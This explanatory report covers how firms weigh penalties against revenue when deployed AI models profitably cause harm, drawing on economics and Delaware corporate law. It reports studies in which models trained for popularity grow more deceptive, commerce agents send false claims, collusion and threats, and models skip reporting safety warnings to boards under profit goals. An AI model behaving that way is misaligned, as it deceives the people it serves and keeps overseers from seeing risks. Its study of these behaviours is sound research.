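# How firms decide between legal risk and revenue when a deployed model does harm and makes money

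## Models that earn money by misbehaving, and who inside a firm can act

In December 2025 xAI gave every user of its chatbot, Grok, tools to generate and edit images, and people soon used them to make sexualized pictures of real people without their consent. After a worldwide backlash, the company limited the tools to paying users. Virginia's attorney general sued in November 2026, arguing that this step "simply made that generation profitable" (Rankin, Associated Press, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*, 2026). The company, since renamed SpaceXSI, replied that it had promptly tightened its protections when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool.

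Profitable misbehavior is conduct by a deployed model that raises the firm's revenue but breaks a law, breaks the firm's own rules, or harms people. Examples include an advertising system that serves scams, as Meta's did, and a chatbot that flatters people into staying longer, as users found OpenAI's GPT-4o did.

Profitable misbehavior by a model differs from ordinary error, which costs the firm money. A chatbot that quotes the wrong price loses a sale or forces a refund, so the firm has a commercial reason to fix it. It also differs from planned misconduct, which an employee decides on beforehand, as when a sales manager writes false claims into a script. But an accident becomes a choice if staff learn what a model is doing and leave it running because it makes money. The two sides in the Grok case disagree about whether the company made such a choice. Virginia calls the weak safeguards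 "not a failure but a feature", while the company describes misuse by outsiders.

### How it arises without a plan

A model can come to do harm without anyone at the firm wanting it to. Developers tune a model toward something they can count, such as clicks, sales, approval or correct predictions, which makes it produce more of whatever scores well. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 2 in 100 of a model's sales pitches contain a made-up product feature, and that such a pitch beats one without made-up features 60 percent of the time. A developer generates pitches in pairs, keeps each winner and trains the model on the winners. About 2.4 in 100 of the winners contain a made-up feature, a slightly higher share than in the model's original output, and another round can raise the share again. The procedure doesn't penalize made-up features unless someone adds a penalty, which requires first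 noticing them and finding a way to count them.

Large firms optimize for popularity in this way. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta improved the character chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, with the stated goal of raising user engagement. The team logged real conversations and trained scoring models on annotators' preferences and on signals such as whether a user wrote back within ten minutes. It used the scores to select training examples and tune the next chatbot, then ran seven-day A/B tests, which give two versions to different users and compare the results. Seven of the eight models deployed after the public launch raised engagement, by up to 8.8 percent in breadth and 19.4 percent in depth. The team also filtered its data for safety and privacy, but a seven-day test is poorly suited to detecting harm that takes months to build up.

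Companion apps make money fairly directly from engagement. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) points out that their revenue comes from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising. The firms that run them therefore have a reason to keep a user from leaving when the user says goodbye.

### An experiment with pitches, speeches and posts

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether training a model for popularity produces misconduct as a side effect. They gave two small open-weight language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, three jobs: writing a sales pitch from an Amazon product description, a campaign speech from a candidate's biography, and a social media post from a news article. They instructed the models to stay faithful to the source in every job. Each job had 1,024 training items. For each item, the model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people, all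 played by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, commented on both and picked one.

El and Zou then trained the models in two ways. Rejection fine-tuning teaches the model to reproduce the version that the majority picked and discards the other. Text feedback does the same but also trains the model to predict what each member of the audience thought. For the test they set trained against untrained models on 1,024 fresh items per job, and had another model, GPT-4o, check the texts. In pitches it looked for conduct that US consumer law would probably treat as unfair or deceptive, and in speeches and posts for figures that did not appear in the source. Training with text feedback gave these results:

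| Job | Model | Win rate against untrained model | Harm counted | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | Unsupported figures | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | Unsupported figures | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | Unsupported figures | 7.78% | 5.53% |
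| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | Unsupported figures | 1.66% | 4.79% |

In further checks, populist phrases in the speeches and encouragement of unsafe acts in the posts became more common for both models. Qwen's posts fit the theory best because they won more often and the share with unsupported figures nearly tripled. Llama's posts contradict the theory because they became both more popular and more accurate.

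The sales results are weaker than their fame suggests. Llama went from about 23 misleading pitches in 1,024 to about 27, a rise smaller than the variation between repeated runs of the same check on the untrained model. Qwen's pitches misled more often but sold hardly any better. The abstract pairs a 6.3 percent increase in sales with a 14.0 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods, the first from rejection fine-tuning and the second from text feedback. The "increase in sales" is also a margin over an even split of simulated choices, with no real money involved.

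El and Zou compared their simulated audience with a real one by showing 38 people 49 pairs of pitches, each with one pitch by the untrained Llama and one by the version trained with text feedback. The respondents preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2 percent, very close to the simulated result. But the test did not examine whether false pitches appealed more than honest ones, and the respondents never received a product that failed to match its description. El and Zou note that real users can draw on outside knowledge and punish a fabrication.

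The simulated audience was also unusual. Its members were based on short character sketches, and the published samples include Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. When El and Zou used plain demographic profiles instead, the trained models still won, but the pattern of harms changed. On average, misrepresentation in sales still rose by 18.0 percent and populist language by 19.3 percent, while unsupported figures in speeches did not change and encouragement of unsafe acts fell by 5.7 percent. Selecting for popularity can therefore make a model more dishonest despite its instructions, but the size and sometimes the direction of the effect depend on the model, the job and the audience.

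*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) describes two small Qwen models that were rewarded only for shifting a listener's beliefs. After training, they produced more than four times as many fabrications per game.

Some models misbehave in business without extra training. Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, studied 13 frontier models running rival vending-machine businesses in a year-long simulation. The models were told to operate profitably and given no guidance on conduct. Of the 2,583 emails they exchanged, 12.6 percent contained false claims, manipulation, collusion or threats. False claims were the most common, and a shortage of stock raised the odds of such an email by more than half. Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Toolflation*, gave AI agents selling software tools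 one instruction, which was to get selected more often. With all five production models tested, the sellers began to advertise information that their tools supplied less than half the time.

### What each person in the firm answers for

How a firm responds to a model's misbehavior depends on who notices it and what the firm pays them to achieve. Product and growth teams build the features and are responsible for user numbers, engagement and revenue. A model that misbehaves profitably improves their results, and in practice these teams often hold the decision right, which is the recognized power to launch, change, hold back or withdraw a model.

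Safety staff (usually called integrity staff at social media companies) are accountable for how much harmful material or behavior gets through. They are at a disadvantage in any argument about money because their successes are harms that did not happen, while the revenue they cost the firm shows up on a dashboard within days.

Outsiders easily confuse the two executives who deal with the law. The general counsel is the firm's top lawyer, who advises and defends it and whose success means losing few cases in court. The chief compliance officer (CCO) runs the program meant to keep the firm within the law, and answers for violations that the program should have prevented or caught. The general counsel may tolerate a lawsuit that the firm can win, but the CCO still has to stop the violation behind it. The CCO's power to do this varies from firm to firm.

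The chief executive is accountable for both growth and scandals, and can overrule everyone mentioned so far. The board of directors oversees the firm for its shareholders and can replace the chief executive, but it knows mostly what management chooses to report.

### The three lines

The three lines model is auditors' standard scheme for arranging these roles. According to *The Three Lines in 2026* (2026), an essay by the risk software vendor Protecht, Britain's financial regulator observed in 2003 that many firms already worked this way, and the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international body, spread the idea with a position paper in 2013. The current version, one of the IIA's *Statements of Position*, dates from July 8, 2026.

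The three lines model, as Mims (2026) summarizes it in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*, divides responsibility for risk among three groups. Business units, the first line, run the product and are responsible for its risks and controls. Compliance and risk specialists, the second line, supply expertise, monitor the business units and challenge them. Internal audit, the third line, independently checks whether the whole arrangement works and reports to the board. In a firm that makes AI systems, *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (2023) puts the department that develops and operates the system in the first line and the risk management department in the second. A safety team is harder to place because it may run a product's filters every day, which is first-line work, and also exist to challenge the product's managers, which is second-line work.

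The scheme leaves the decision with the people who gain from the model. In Protecht's summary, business units decide, specialists help them decide well, and auditors check how the decision was made. The same essay says that managers care mainly about objectives and performance targets. A compliance officer who objects to a profitable model can therefore escalate the objection, but the scheme itself gives the officer no veto. Internal audit cannot stop the model either, because it must stay out of management decisions to remain independent.

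Firms that use language models to sort internal warnings may unintentionally reduce how many reach the board. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) tested eight models on documents from a fictional manufacturer. In one document, workplace accidents rose from one to two to four over three quarters, while the safety coordinator gave assurances that the total was below the reporting threshold. The models recommended telling the board in 74.4 percent of trials when no business objective was stated, but in only 60.5 percent when the instructions said the primary objective was to maximize profitability, even though those instructions also warned against failing to report material risks.

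The eight models, all from 2025, differed widely. OpenAI's o4-mini and xAI's Grok 3 Mini became much more likely to dismiss a warning, while Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 did not change. So's cases were deliberately borderline, and every model raised the alarm when the violation was unmistakable.

### What the firm stands to lose

Legal exposure lets compliance staff attach a potential financial cost to the conduct they object to. It covers the fines, damages, court orders and personal liability that the firm or its officers may face.

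Regulators and state attorneys general seek fines, often counted per violation. Rankin reported that Virginia wants $2,500 for each willful violation in the Grok case, with the number to be proved at trial. At that rate, 100,000 violations would cost $250 million, so how the court counts violations matters more than the rate. States had already won $942 million from Meta on consumer-protection claims when eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The states argue that OpenAI engineered ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging, then abused users' trust by reinforcing delusions and giving dangerous medical advice. OpenAI answered that ChatGPT has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect.

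Private damages go to the people harmed or to their families. In the week of the states' action, private plaintiffs filed five more complaints against OpenAI, which Bernard and Hendrix list in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). Chatbot companies also have less protection than social networks had. Section 230, the US law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post, has failed in court as a defense for chatbots, as Stan reported in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (2026).

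Courts can order a firm to change how its product operates and to give up revenue. Virginia has asked a judge to forbid further violations and to make the companies surrender any "ill-gotten gains". A firm that is only fined still profits if the conduct earned more than the fine, but having to surrender all the gains would remove its reason to tolerate the conduct.

A lawsuit over a model's harms can name individuals as well as the firm. Kentucky sued the maker of the chatbot service Character.AI and its two founders over child safety in January 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Kentucky Sues Character.AI and Its Founders Over Child Safety, Complaint Shows* (2026). No court is known to have ruled on the allegations. The company has since filed for bankruptcy, which may leave little for claimants to collect from it. Forty attorneys general warn that a buyer could also reverse the company's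 voluntary limits on minors' access, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

A firm that discovers profitable misbehavior has to estimate these losses and their likelihood, then weigh them against revenue it can already see. Its directors have to know whether corporate law lets them treat a violation as a cost of business. Someone must have the authority to decide, and it is unclear whether giving compliance and risk officers more of that authority changes what firms do. AI developers face the same problem when they decide whether to release or withdraw a model, and lenders face it when a fairer model predicts less accurately. All of these firms also choose how hard to look for the harm, what to write down and whom to tell.

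## How expected penalties are weighed against revenue

The standard economic account of lawbreaking treats it as a choice like any other. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, a reprint of an essay from 1968, assumed that people break the law when they expect to gain more from it than from using their time and money in other ways. He meant this to cover white-collar offenses and traffic violations as well as robbery. In his notation, the expected utility of an offense is:

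EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

To a firm that cares only about money, an offense is worth Y − pf, where Y is the income from the offense, p is the probability of conviction, and f is the punishment expressed in money. An offense that earns 100 and carries a 25 percent chance of a 300 fine is worth 100 − 75 = 25. The firm goes ahead unless it could earn more than 25 by using the same resources elsewhere.

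A firm that considers only its expected penalty, meaning the chance of being caught times the fine, is indifferent between frequent small fines and rare large ones if the expected penalty is the same. Rare large fines are cheaper for the state, because investigators and courts cost money and raising a fine costs almost nothing extra. Becker showed that the cheapest policy against such offenders is a tiny chance of an enormous fine.

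### A model that keeps running

A deployed model doesn't commit one offense and stop. Suppose that it earns the firm an extra G each year through the misconduct, that each year there is a chance h of enforcement that ends the conduct, and that the firm then pays a penalty F. If h is the same every year, the conduct lasts 1/h years on average, and the expected net gain is:

G/h − F

Suppose the conduct earns a firm 100 a year (G), the chance of being caught each year is 0.25 (h), and the penalty is 300 (F). The conduct lasts four years on average and earns 400, so the firm expects to keep 100 after the penalty, even though it is certain to be caught eventually. Only a penalty above 400 would deter it. Becker's one-year version gives the same answer, since each further year brings in 100 and adds an expected penalty of 75, and the gain of 25 a year adds up to 100 over four years.

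The chance h depends on several things, including whether anyone notices, whether a regulator takes the case and whether the regulator wins. A firm can lower h by hiding what the model does. If concealment halves h to 0.125, expected earnings double to 800, so the firm would pay up to 400 for the concealment.

Real exposure has more parts than a single fine. The table changes one thing at a time in the example.

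| Change | Value of continuing |
|---|---|
| None | 100 |
| Future money discounted at 10% a year | 71 |
| Same discounting, and the firm pays the penalty five years after the conduct ends | 153 |
| Court also takes half of the past gains | −100 |
| Victims also win damages of 150 | −50 |
| Customers leave, costing 100 in lawful profit | 0 |
| Court also orders deletion of the model, costing 150 | −50 |

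Discounting means valuing a future sum at less than the same sum today. By itself, it reduces the value of continuing but leaves the penalty needed to deter the firm at 400, because it reduces gains and penalties alike. A delay in payment does help the firm. If litigation postpones payment until five years after the conduct ends, the penalty has to exceed 644 to deter.

In the example, surrendering all past gains removes the firm's motive only because enforcement always comes eventually. If a firm retires a model before anyone acts, it keeps the money. For a one-off gain of 100 with a 25 percent chance of being caught, surrender alone leaves an expected profit of 75. To reduce that to zero, the court would have to take the 100 and another 300 from a firm that is caught.

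### Orders to delete the model

Unlike a fine, the loss from deletion depends on what the model is worth to the firm, including its lawful uses. If the model also earns 200 a year lawfully, and replacing it takes six months and costs 50, the firm loses 150, as shown in the table. Gesser, Rubin and Gressel, lawyers writing on New York University's compliance blog, argue that destruction can be a powerful deterrent because many complex models took years and millions of dollars to develop and are hard to replace.

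According to the law firm Mintz (2024), the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, first ordered the deletion of algorithms in 2019, when it required the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica to delete any that originated even partly from illegally collected Facebook data. The better-known case is Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever. The FTC alleged that the company switched on face recognition by default for most mobile users and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts, despite promising to delete them. In January 2021 the commissioners voted 5-0 to accept a settlement requiring Everalbum to delete those photos, along with the models and algorithms it had developed from users' uploads. Mintz puts the deadline at ninety days. The company also faced a class action under Illinois's biometric privacy law, which it settled that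 February, according to the law firm Weil.

The FTC has since become less keen on deletion. Hughes and Whitford (2026), in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*, reported that the agency commonly demanded deletion in privacy settlements under its former chair, Lina Khan. In March 2026 Commissioner Mark Meador said that such orders "are viewed as the more extreme measures", but added that all options remained open. A $10 million settlement with Disney over children's privacy had not required deletion.

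On the day Meador spoke, the FTC announced a settlement with the dating site OkCupid that required neither deletion nor payment. The FTC alleged that OkCupid had given an outside company nearly three million user photos, against its own privacy policy. That company was Clarifai, a facial-recognition firm in which OkCupid's founders had invested. The FTC also alleged that since September 2014 OkCupid and its affiliate Match had worked to conceal the sharing, including by trying to obstruct the investigation. The settlement permanently bars OkCupid and Match from misrepresenting their privacy practices. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* reported that Clarifai told a congresswoman's office in April 2026 that it had deleted the photos and any models trained on them. Nobody had accused Clarifai of wrongdoing, and it did not disclose how long the models had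 been in use.

A firm estimating its exposure in 2026 would therefore give a federal deletion order a low probability. At one chance in ten, the expected loss is 15 rather than the full 150, and continuing in the example is worth 85. The legal basis for such an order is also uncertain. Gesser and colleagues point out that the FTC settles most of its cases and can obtain terms by agreement that a court might not grant. A firm willing to litigate could test whether a court would order deletion.

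### Why the manager's sum differs from the firm's

An employee's financial interests can differ from those of the firm, which the example has so far treated as a single person. If the penalty in the example is raised to 600, continuing to run the model costs the firm 200 on average. Suppose a product manager receives 1 percent of the yearly gain as a bonus and plans to leave after two years. She can expect 1.75 in bonuses from letting the model run, and there is a 56 percent chance that she will leave before any enforcement begins. If enforcement begins earlier, the firm pays the 600. Unless she expects to be fired or sued, she has no financial reason to stop the model, even though running it is bad for the firm.

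Holding back bonuses would weaken that motive. If the firm kept the manager's bonuses until the end of the seventh year and canceled them if enforcement came first, she would have only a 13 percent chance of collecting them. But even if she lost them, she would be no worse off than if she had stopped the conduct and earned no bonus from it. To give her a reason to stop, the firm would have to put her other pay at risk or reward her for stopping. Either could be unfair to managers who had no way of knowing what a model was doing, and people who face that risk will want higher salaries.

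Top executives are paid largely in shares and options, which could encourage or discourage violations. A violation that saves money may lift the share price before anyone detects it, but an executive who holds many shares also has more to lose from a penalty. Bouwmeester and Matthaei tested this on US firms that regulators had fined at least once since 2000, in *The link between executive remuneration incentives and regulatory noncompliance* (2026). Firms whose executives received more of their pay in equity had more violations, and firms that paid higher fixed salaries relative to their size had fewer.

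The link between equity-heavy pay and violations may not be causal, because firms that choose such pay may differ in other ways. The data also consist mainly of employment, environmental and safety fines, often for decisions made far below executive level. The analysis counts only violations that regulators caught and assumes that accidental ones are rare enough to ignore. How far the result applies to an advertising model or a chatbot is unknown. One earlier study that Bouwmeester and Matthaei review found that firms had fewer violations when their pay plans excluded certain cost savings from executives' rewards, which suggests a remedy.

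Pay incentives can undermine a compliance system even when it reliably detects violations. In *Splitting Caremark's Atom*, Bubb and Cohen (2026) give the example of a trucking company that reliably detects when drivers exceed their legal hours but pays them for delivery targets they can meet only by doing so. An AI firm would be in the same position if its safety team measured how often a chatbot flattered users while the product team's bonuses depended on how long users spent chatting.

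Legal scholars Bubb and Cohen see several obstacles to using penalties on individuals as a deterrent. Outsiders struggle to work out who inside a firm was responsible, and sometimes no single person was. The penalty needed to deter may be more than an individual can pay. And if the firm keeps the gains, it still has a reason to encourage or hide the conduct. Delaware law also lets a company buy insurance for its directors, even for losses the company itself could not reimburse. Some pressure remains, since an insurer can charge a badly run firm more.

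### Prices and sanctions

A firm that weighs a penalty against revenue is treating the penalty as a price. *Prices and Sanctions* (Cooter, 1984) distinguishes prices from sanctions, though the two can look identical in a firm's accounts. In the definitions that Bubb and Cohen quote, a price is "money extracted for doing what is permitted", and a sanction is a "detriment imposed for doing what is forbidden". A tax on each ton of pollution is a price, and the factory is supposed to decide how much to emit. A fine for running a red light is a sanction, because the driver is supposed to stop however much the trip is worth.

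Bubb and Cohen suggest telling a price from a sanction by what makes the penalty grow, since the amount of money doesn't settle the question. Prices generally rise with the harm done, whereas a penalty that rises with intent, recklessness or repetition is a sanction. By that test, the $2,500 that Virginia seeks for each willful violation in the Grok case is a sanction, while the refund a firm owes after its chatbot misquotes a fare is closer to a price. A penalty that doesn't rise with intent may still be a sanction, because some outright bans, including the one on running red lights, apply regardless of intent.

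Bubb and Cohen cite two economically minded lawyers, Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel, who held that managers have no general obligation to avoid profitable regulatory violations, because the penalties indicate how much a firm should spend on compliance. If the expected penalty equals the harm to others, and the firm's gain equals the benefit to society, then a firm that weighs its gain against the penalty will break the rule only when the benefit to society exceeds the harm.

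Bubb and Cohen reply that neither condition usually holds. Legislators set penalties to make people comply, and they base them on things that courts can measure. The US Clean Water Act, for instance, allows fines for each day of violation, regardless of how much harm the pollution does. Federal sentencing guidelines raise a company's fine when senior managers were involved, even though their involvement doesn't make a spill more damaging. The firm's gain is also often a poor measure of benefit to society. Money earned by fraud is taken from the victims, so the most profitable fraud may be the most important to prevent.

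Their third point is that a legislature can ban the bribery of foreign officials because it concludes that the damage to those officials' national institutions outweighs the value of the contracts won, even though nobody can put a reliable figure on that damage. The ban reflects this conclusion, rather than the size of the fine. Multiplying the fine to make up for undetected cases, as Becker's approach recommends, doesn't help if the original amount never measured the harm.

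A fine large enough to eliminate violations could ruin firms that had made a reasonable effort to prevent them, because even a careful firm can't prevent every violation by every employee. Other firms would spend more on prevention than the harm justified, or would be unable to pay the fine.

The case against treating sanctions as prices is strongest where the rule is clear, as with fraud. It gives less guidance when no court has decided whether a model's behavior is illegal, because a firm that doesn't know what the rule requires can't simply comply and has to estimate its legal risk. Bubb and Cohen defend compliance as a general habit for firms, but they do not claim that it gives the better result under every law. Separately, Delaware law bars directors from knowingly choosing a profitable violation of the law.

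### Where the calculation breaks down

A firm that wants to treat penalties as prices needs to know the yearly chance of enforcement, the most important number in the calculation, but it usually has to guess. In the example, expected earnings are 400 if that chance is 25 percent, 1,000 if it is 10 percent and 2,000 if it is 5 percent. A new kind of model harm has no enforcement record to show which is right, so someone who wants to keep the product running can pick the lowest probability without saying anything provably false. Firms do estimate penalties, as Meta did for its scam advertising, but a precise-looking total may rest on very little evidence.

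The chance of a penalty, h, can also change over time. A model that reaches more people draws more complaints, so h can rise along with the gain, G. A change of leadership at one agency can lower h for a few years, but the next leadership may still be able to challenge the conduct.

Calculating the expected penalty can raise it, because the calculation is evidence that the firm knew about the violation. Suppose the conduct earns 400, and the fine is 300 if nobody at the firm knew about the violation but 600 if an investigator can prove that managers knew. Continuing gains 100 in the first case and loses 200 in the second. A memo that calculates the gain of 100 is itself proof of knowledge, so if there is more than a one-in-three chance that it will surface, the firm should expect to lose money by continuing. Jurors who read such a memo may also add punitive damages. A purely self-interested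 firm can either stop the conduct or avoid learning about it, and the second often costs less in the short run.

Some harms carry no penalty. The Next Web noted that the FTC had no authority to fine OkCupid for the type of violation involved. In other cases, each user loses too little to justify a lawsuit, can't show that a chatbot caused the harm, or was harmed by conduct that no law forbids. When the expected penalty is zero, weighing it against revenue always favors continuing, however serious the harm. A firm that stops in such a case does so to keep its customers, to follow its own rules, or because someone with the power to stop the conduct thinks it is wrong.

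<!-- Note for the editor: Armour, Gordon and Min is left out although the brief asks for it. The journal page was refused as "not to be used", it is unclear whether that covers the 2018 draft, and the draft is marked not to be quoted or cited without permission. If its use is cleared, it belongs under "Why the manager's sum differs from the firm's". -->

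## What corporate law says about profiting from illegality

Under Delaware law, a board may not choose to break the law, even if it learns that the violation earns more than the likely penalty. Most large US companies are incorporated in Delaware, so its law governs the duties that directors and officers owe those companies, wherever the companies do business.

The main statement of the rule is *In re Massey Energy* (2011), in which Judge Leo Strine wrote that nobody running a Delaware company can be loyal to it "by knowingly causing it to seek profit by violating the law". Shareholders had sued over the conduct of a coal company whose mine exploded in 2010, killing 29 people. They alleged that the chief executive knowingly flouted mine safety laws, openly fought the regulators and put miners at risk to save money. Strine was ruling at an early stage and found only that the accusation was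 plausible. A later judge, Zurn, called Massey's facts extreme in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (2026).

Bubb and Cohen trace the rule to Delaware's corporate charters, which the state grants only for lawful business. Directors who knowingly take a company into unlawful business therefore exceed their authority, even if every shareholder gains. They call this the duty of obedience.

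The duty does not cover every broken obligation, and Delaware judges accept that a board may break a contract if the benefits exceed the costs, because the other side can collect damages. An AI firm may therefore break a contract with a supplier and pay damages, but it may not keep running a model that it knows is breaking consumer law just because the fine is small.

### The argument for breaking rules when it pays

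In a 1982 article on takeovers, Easterbrook and Fischel argued that managers may, and should, break economic regulations when doing so is profitable. They treated penalties as a guide to how much a firm should spend on compliance.

In 2008 the legal scholar Stephen Bainbridge and two co-authors argued that a board that studies the costs and benefits of breaking the law has made an informed decision, which the business judgment rule should protect. Under that rule, judges presume that directors acted in good faith and with reasonable care, and do not second-guess ordinary business decisions.

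Bubb and Cohen review several replies from critics. Cynthia Williams argued against the idea that penalties measure what compliance is worth, and assumed that companies are obliged to obey the law. Kent Greenfield argued that shareholders, workers and others with a stake in a company would have agreed to a ban on illegality if they had bargained over it in advance. Alan Palmiter based the duty to obey the law on the company's legitimacy as a social institution. Even Milton Friedman, the economist known for arguing that a company's job is to make profits, said it must keep to "the basic rules of the society".

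Bubb and Cohen question whether firms should decide which laws are bad, since the firms that gain most from breaking a rule are also the most likely to call it inefficient. A firm that objects to a rule can lobby for repeal, ask for a waiver or challenge the rule in court. The best counterexample is a start-up that gets an outdated or protectionist rule changed by defying it, but its founders are seeking profit, and the public won't necessarily gain as well. Easterbrook and Fischel may be right about some obsolete regulations, but their view is wrong about what Delaware law allows directors to do.

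### The oversight duty

Directors could easily evade a ban on knowing violations if the law let them avoid finding out. In 1963 the Delaware Supreme Court held that directors with no grounds for suspicion did not need a "corporate system of espionage" to catch employees breaking the law. In 1996 William Allen, the head of Delaware's court for company disputes, the Court of Chancery, asked more of directors in a case about Caremark, a health-care company that had violated a federal ban on kickbacks.

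Allen held that directors must try in good faith to make sure that a reasonable reporting system keeps them informed about the business and its compliance with the law. He left the design of the system to the board. Directors would be personally liable only for a "sustained or systematic failure" of oversight.

In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court set out two ways directors can breach their duty of oversight. They can fail completely to set up a reporting system, or they can have one and consciously fail to monitor it. Ignoring warning signs, or "red flags", usually falls under the second. Either way, shareholders must prove bad faith, meaning the directors knew they were not doing their job. Gross negligence, which in Delaware company law is close to recklessness, isn't enough. The difference matters because a Delaware company's charter can excuse its directors from paying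 damages for carelessness, but not for bad faith.

The duty had little effect until *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), which arose from a listeria outbreak in ice cream made by Blue Bell Creameries. Three people died, and the company recalled all its products and laid off more than a third of its workers. The board had no food safety committee, no regular discussion of food safety and no procedure for sending safety reports to the directors. Blue Bell argued that it had followed food regulations and that managers had briefed the board on general operations. The Delaware Supreme Court found this insufficient because food safety was "essential and mission critical" to a company that sold only ice cream, and it let the suit proceed.

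Sexual harassment at McDonald's led to two rulings in 2023. In the first, on a claim against the company's former head of human resources, Vice Chancellor Travis Laster held that officers owe a duty of oversight, as directors do. Most officers have to oversee only their own area and report problems upward, while a chief executive's duty covers the whole company. The head of an advertising or chatbot business could therefore be liable for hiding a model's violations from the board, but again only if they acted in bad faith.

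In the second ruling, Laster explained that if directors make no effort to monitor a legal risk central to the business, a court can infer bad faith from that alone. If the risk is peripheral, shareholders need other evidence, and a good-faith decision to spend nothing on monitoring it will usually stand. A warning that reaches the directors counts in both cases.

Bubb and Cohen point out that this gives boards an incentive not to look at peripheral risks. A reporting channel may bring warnings that the board can't safely ignore, and without one shareholders have little evidence to prove bad faith. In their comparison, a technology company faces much weaker pressure to detect foreign bribery than a drug company does to monitor drug safety, although the ban on bribery is just as binding.

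The duty also has little force when a company breaks no law. In 2009 the Court of Chancery dismissed a claim that Citigroup's directors had failed to monitor the bank's exposure to risky mortgages, and no Delaware decision has imposed liability purely for failing to monitor a business risk. If a company's chatbot makes users miserable but the company breaks no law, its directors therefore face almost no risk of liability under this duty, even if the chatbot ruins the company's reputation.

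### How hard the claims are to win

*Duty of Oversight* (2026) quotes Allen calling oversight "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff. One reason is that shareholders must first ask the board to sue, or show why the directors could not consider that request impartially, because the claim and any money recovered belong to the company. Shareholders usually try to show that most of the directors are likely to be liable. They must do this with specific facts before the case can proceed, relying mainly on public records and internal documents they can demand from the company.

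Two suits against Boeing's directors ended very differently. The first followed the 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. It survived a motion to dismiss because the board had no committee responsible for airplane safety and no regular process for safety reports. The parties settled for $237.5 million and reforms that included a safety committee.

In January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew off a Boeing jet at about 15,000 feet. Workers had removed four bolts during a repair and never put them back. Shareholders sued again, this time with ninety-five pages of allegations about reports that the board had received and, they argued, ignored. On August 13, 2026, Zurn dismissed the case, agreeing with the company's lawyers that "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is". Many of the reports concerned business risks, such as inexperienced staff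 and defective parts from suppliers. The shareholders hadn't shown that others, including those on debris left inside aircraft, were connected to the missing bolts.

The reports on "stamping" were harder to dismiss. Workers stamp a manufacturing step to certify that it is complete, and some were doing so incorrectly. According to a 2023 report, the problem had held steady since 2021 and the remedies had not yet brought meaningful improvement. Zurn still found no red flag that called for the board to act, because managers were investigating the causes and retraining staff. That ruling is generous to directors who knew that a compliance problem had outlasted two years of attempted fixes. It means a genuine effort to fix violations can protect a board even while the violations continue.

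The shareholders also argued, as in *Massey*, that the board had put profit above the law by approving production schedules that Boeing could not meet safely. Zurn rejected this because the shareholders had not shown that the schedules were illegal or that the directors knew Boeing couldn't meet them lawfully. Boeing had also postponed some production increases when it found defects. Wachtell Lipton (2026), a law firm that advises boards, welcomed the decision as confirmation that a documented, good-faith effort at oversight protects directors.

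Meta's directors came closer to a judgment. Shareholders sued them over the Cambridge Analytica affair and the privacy failures behind the Federal Trade Commission's 2019 order against Facebook. The trial opened on July 16, 2025, but the parties settled before Mark Zuckerberg had to testify, so the court never ruled on whether the directors had acted in bad faith. The court has approved the $190 million settlement, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta's $190 Million Settlement Gets Approval* (2026). Insurers paid the money.

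The Blue Bell case was the first to go through a full trial, which ran from February 24 to March 25, 2026. A company executive testified that Blue Bell found possible listeria contamination in its products in 2011, and that the chief executive at the time stopped further testing and sent the products out for sale, according to Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Exec Says Then-CEO Rejected Testing* (2026). Judge Nathan Cook pressed the company's leaders on what they had known and when. Unlike Meta's directors, they had no insurer to fund a settlement, as the title of Bloomberg Law's *Why Blue Bell Went to Trial Without D&O Coverage* (2026) indicates.

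Even so, Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) called a win for the directors highly probable. No ruling is known as of early December 2026. If the court finds bad faith, boards would have their first example of conduct that loses such a case at trial.

### A proposal to split the duty

Bubb and Cohen think that the oversight duty works badly because it has two purposes. One is to protect shareholders from inattentive managers, and the other is to make companies obey laws that protect everyone else. Delaware courts usually let a claim through only when both are at stake, meaning that the company broke a law and the law was central to its business. Bubb and Cohen would replace the oversight duty with two separate ones:

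| | Duty to monitor the business | Duty to monitor legal compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Covers | Performance and major operational risks, legal or not | Laws that forbid conduct, whether or not they are central to the business |
| Liability for inattention | Gross negligence | Gross negligence |
| Can the charter excuse directors from damages? | Yes, except for bad faith | No |
| Damages | The company's losses minus its gains | The company's losses, ignoring its gains |

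Choosing to let the company break the law would still count as bad faith. Boards could keep weighing a safeguard's cost against the number of violations it would prevent, but they could not treat the profits from a violation as a reason to allow it.

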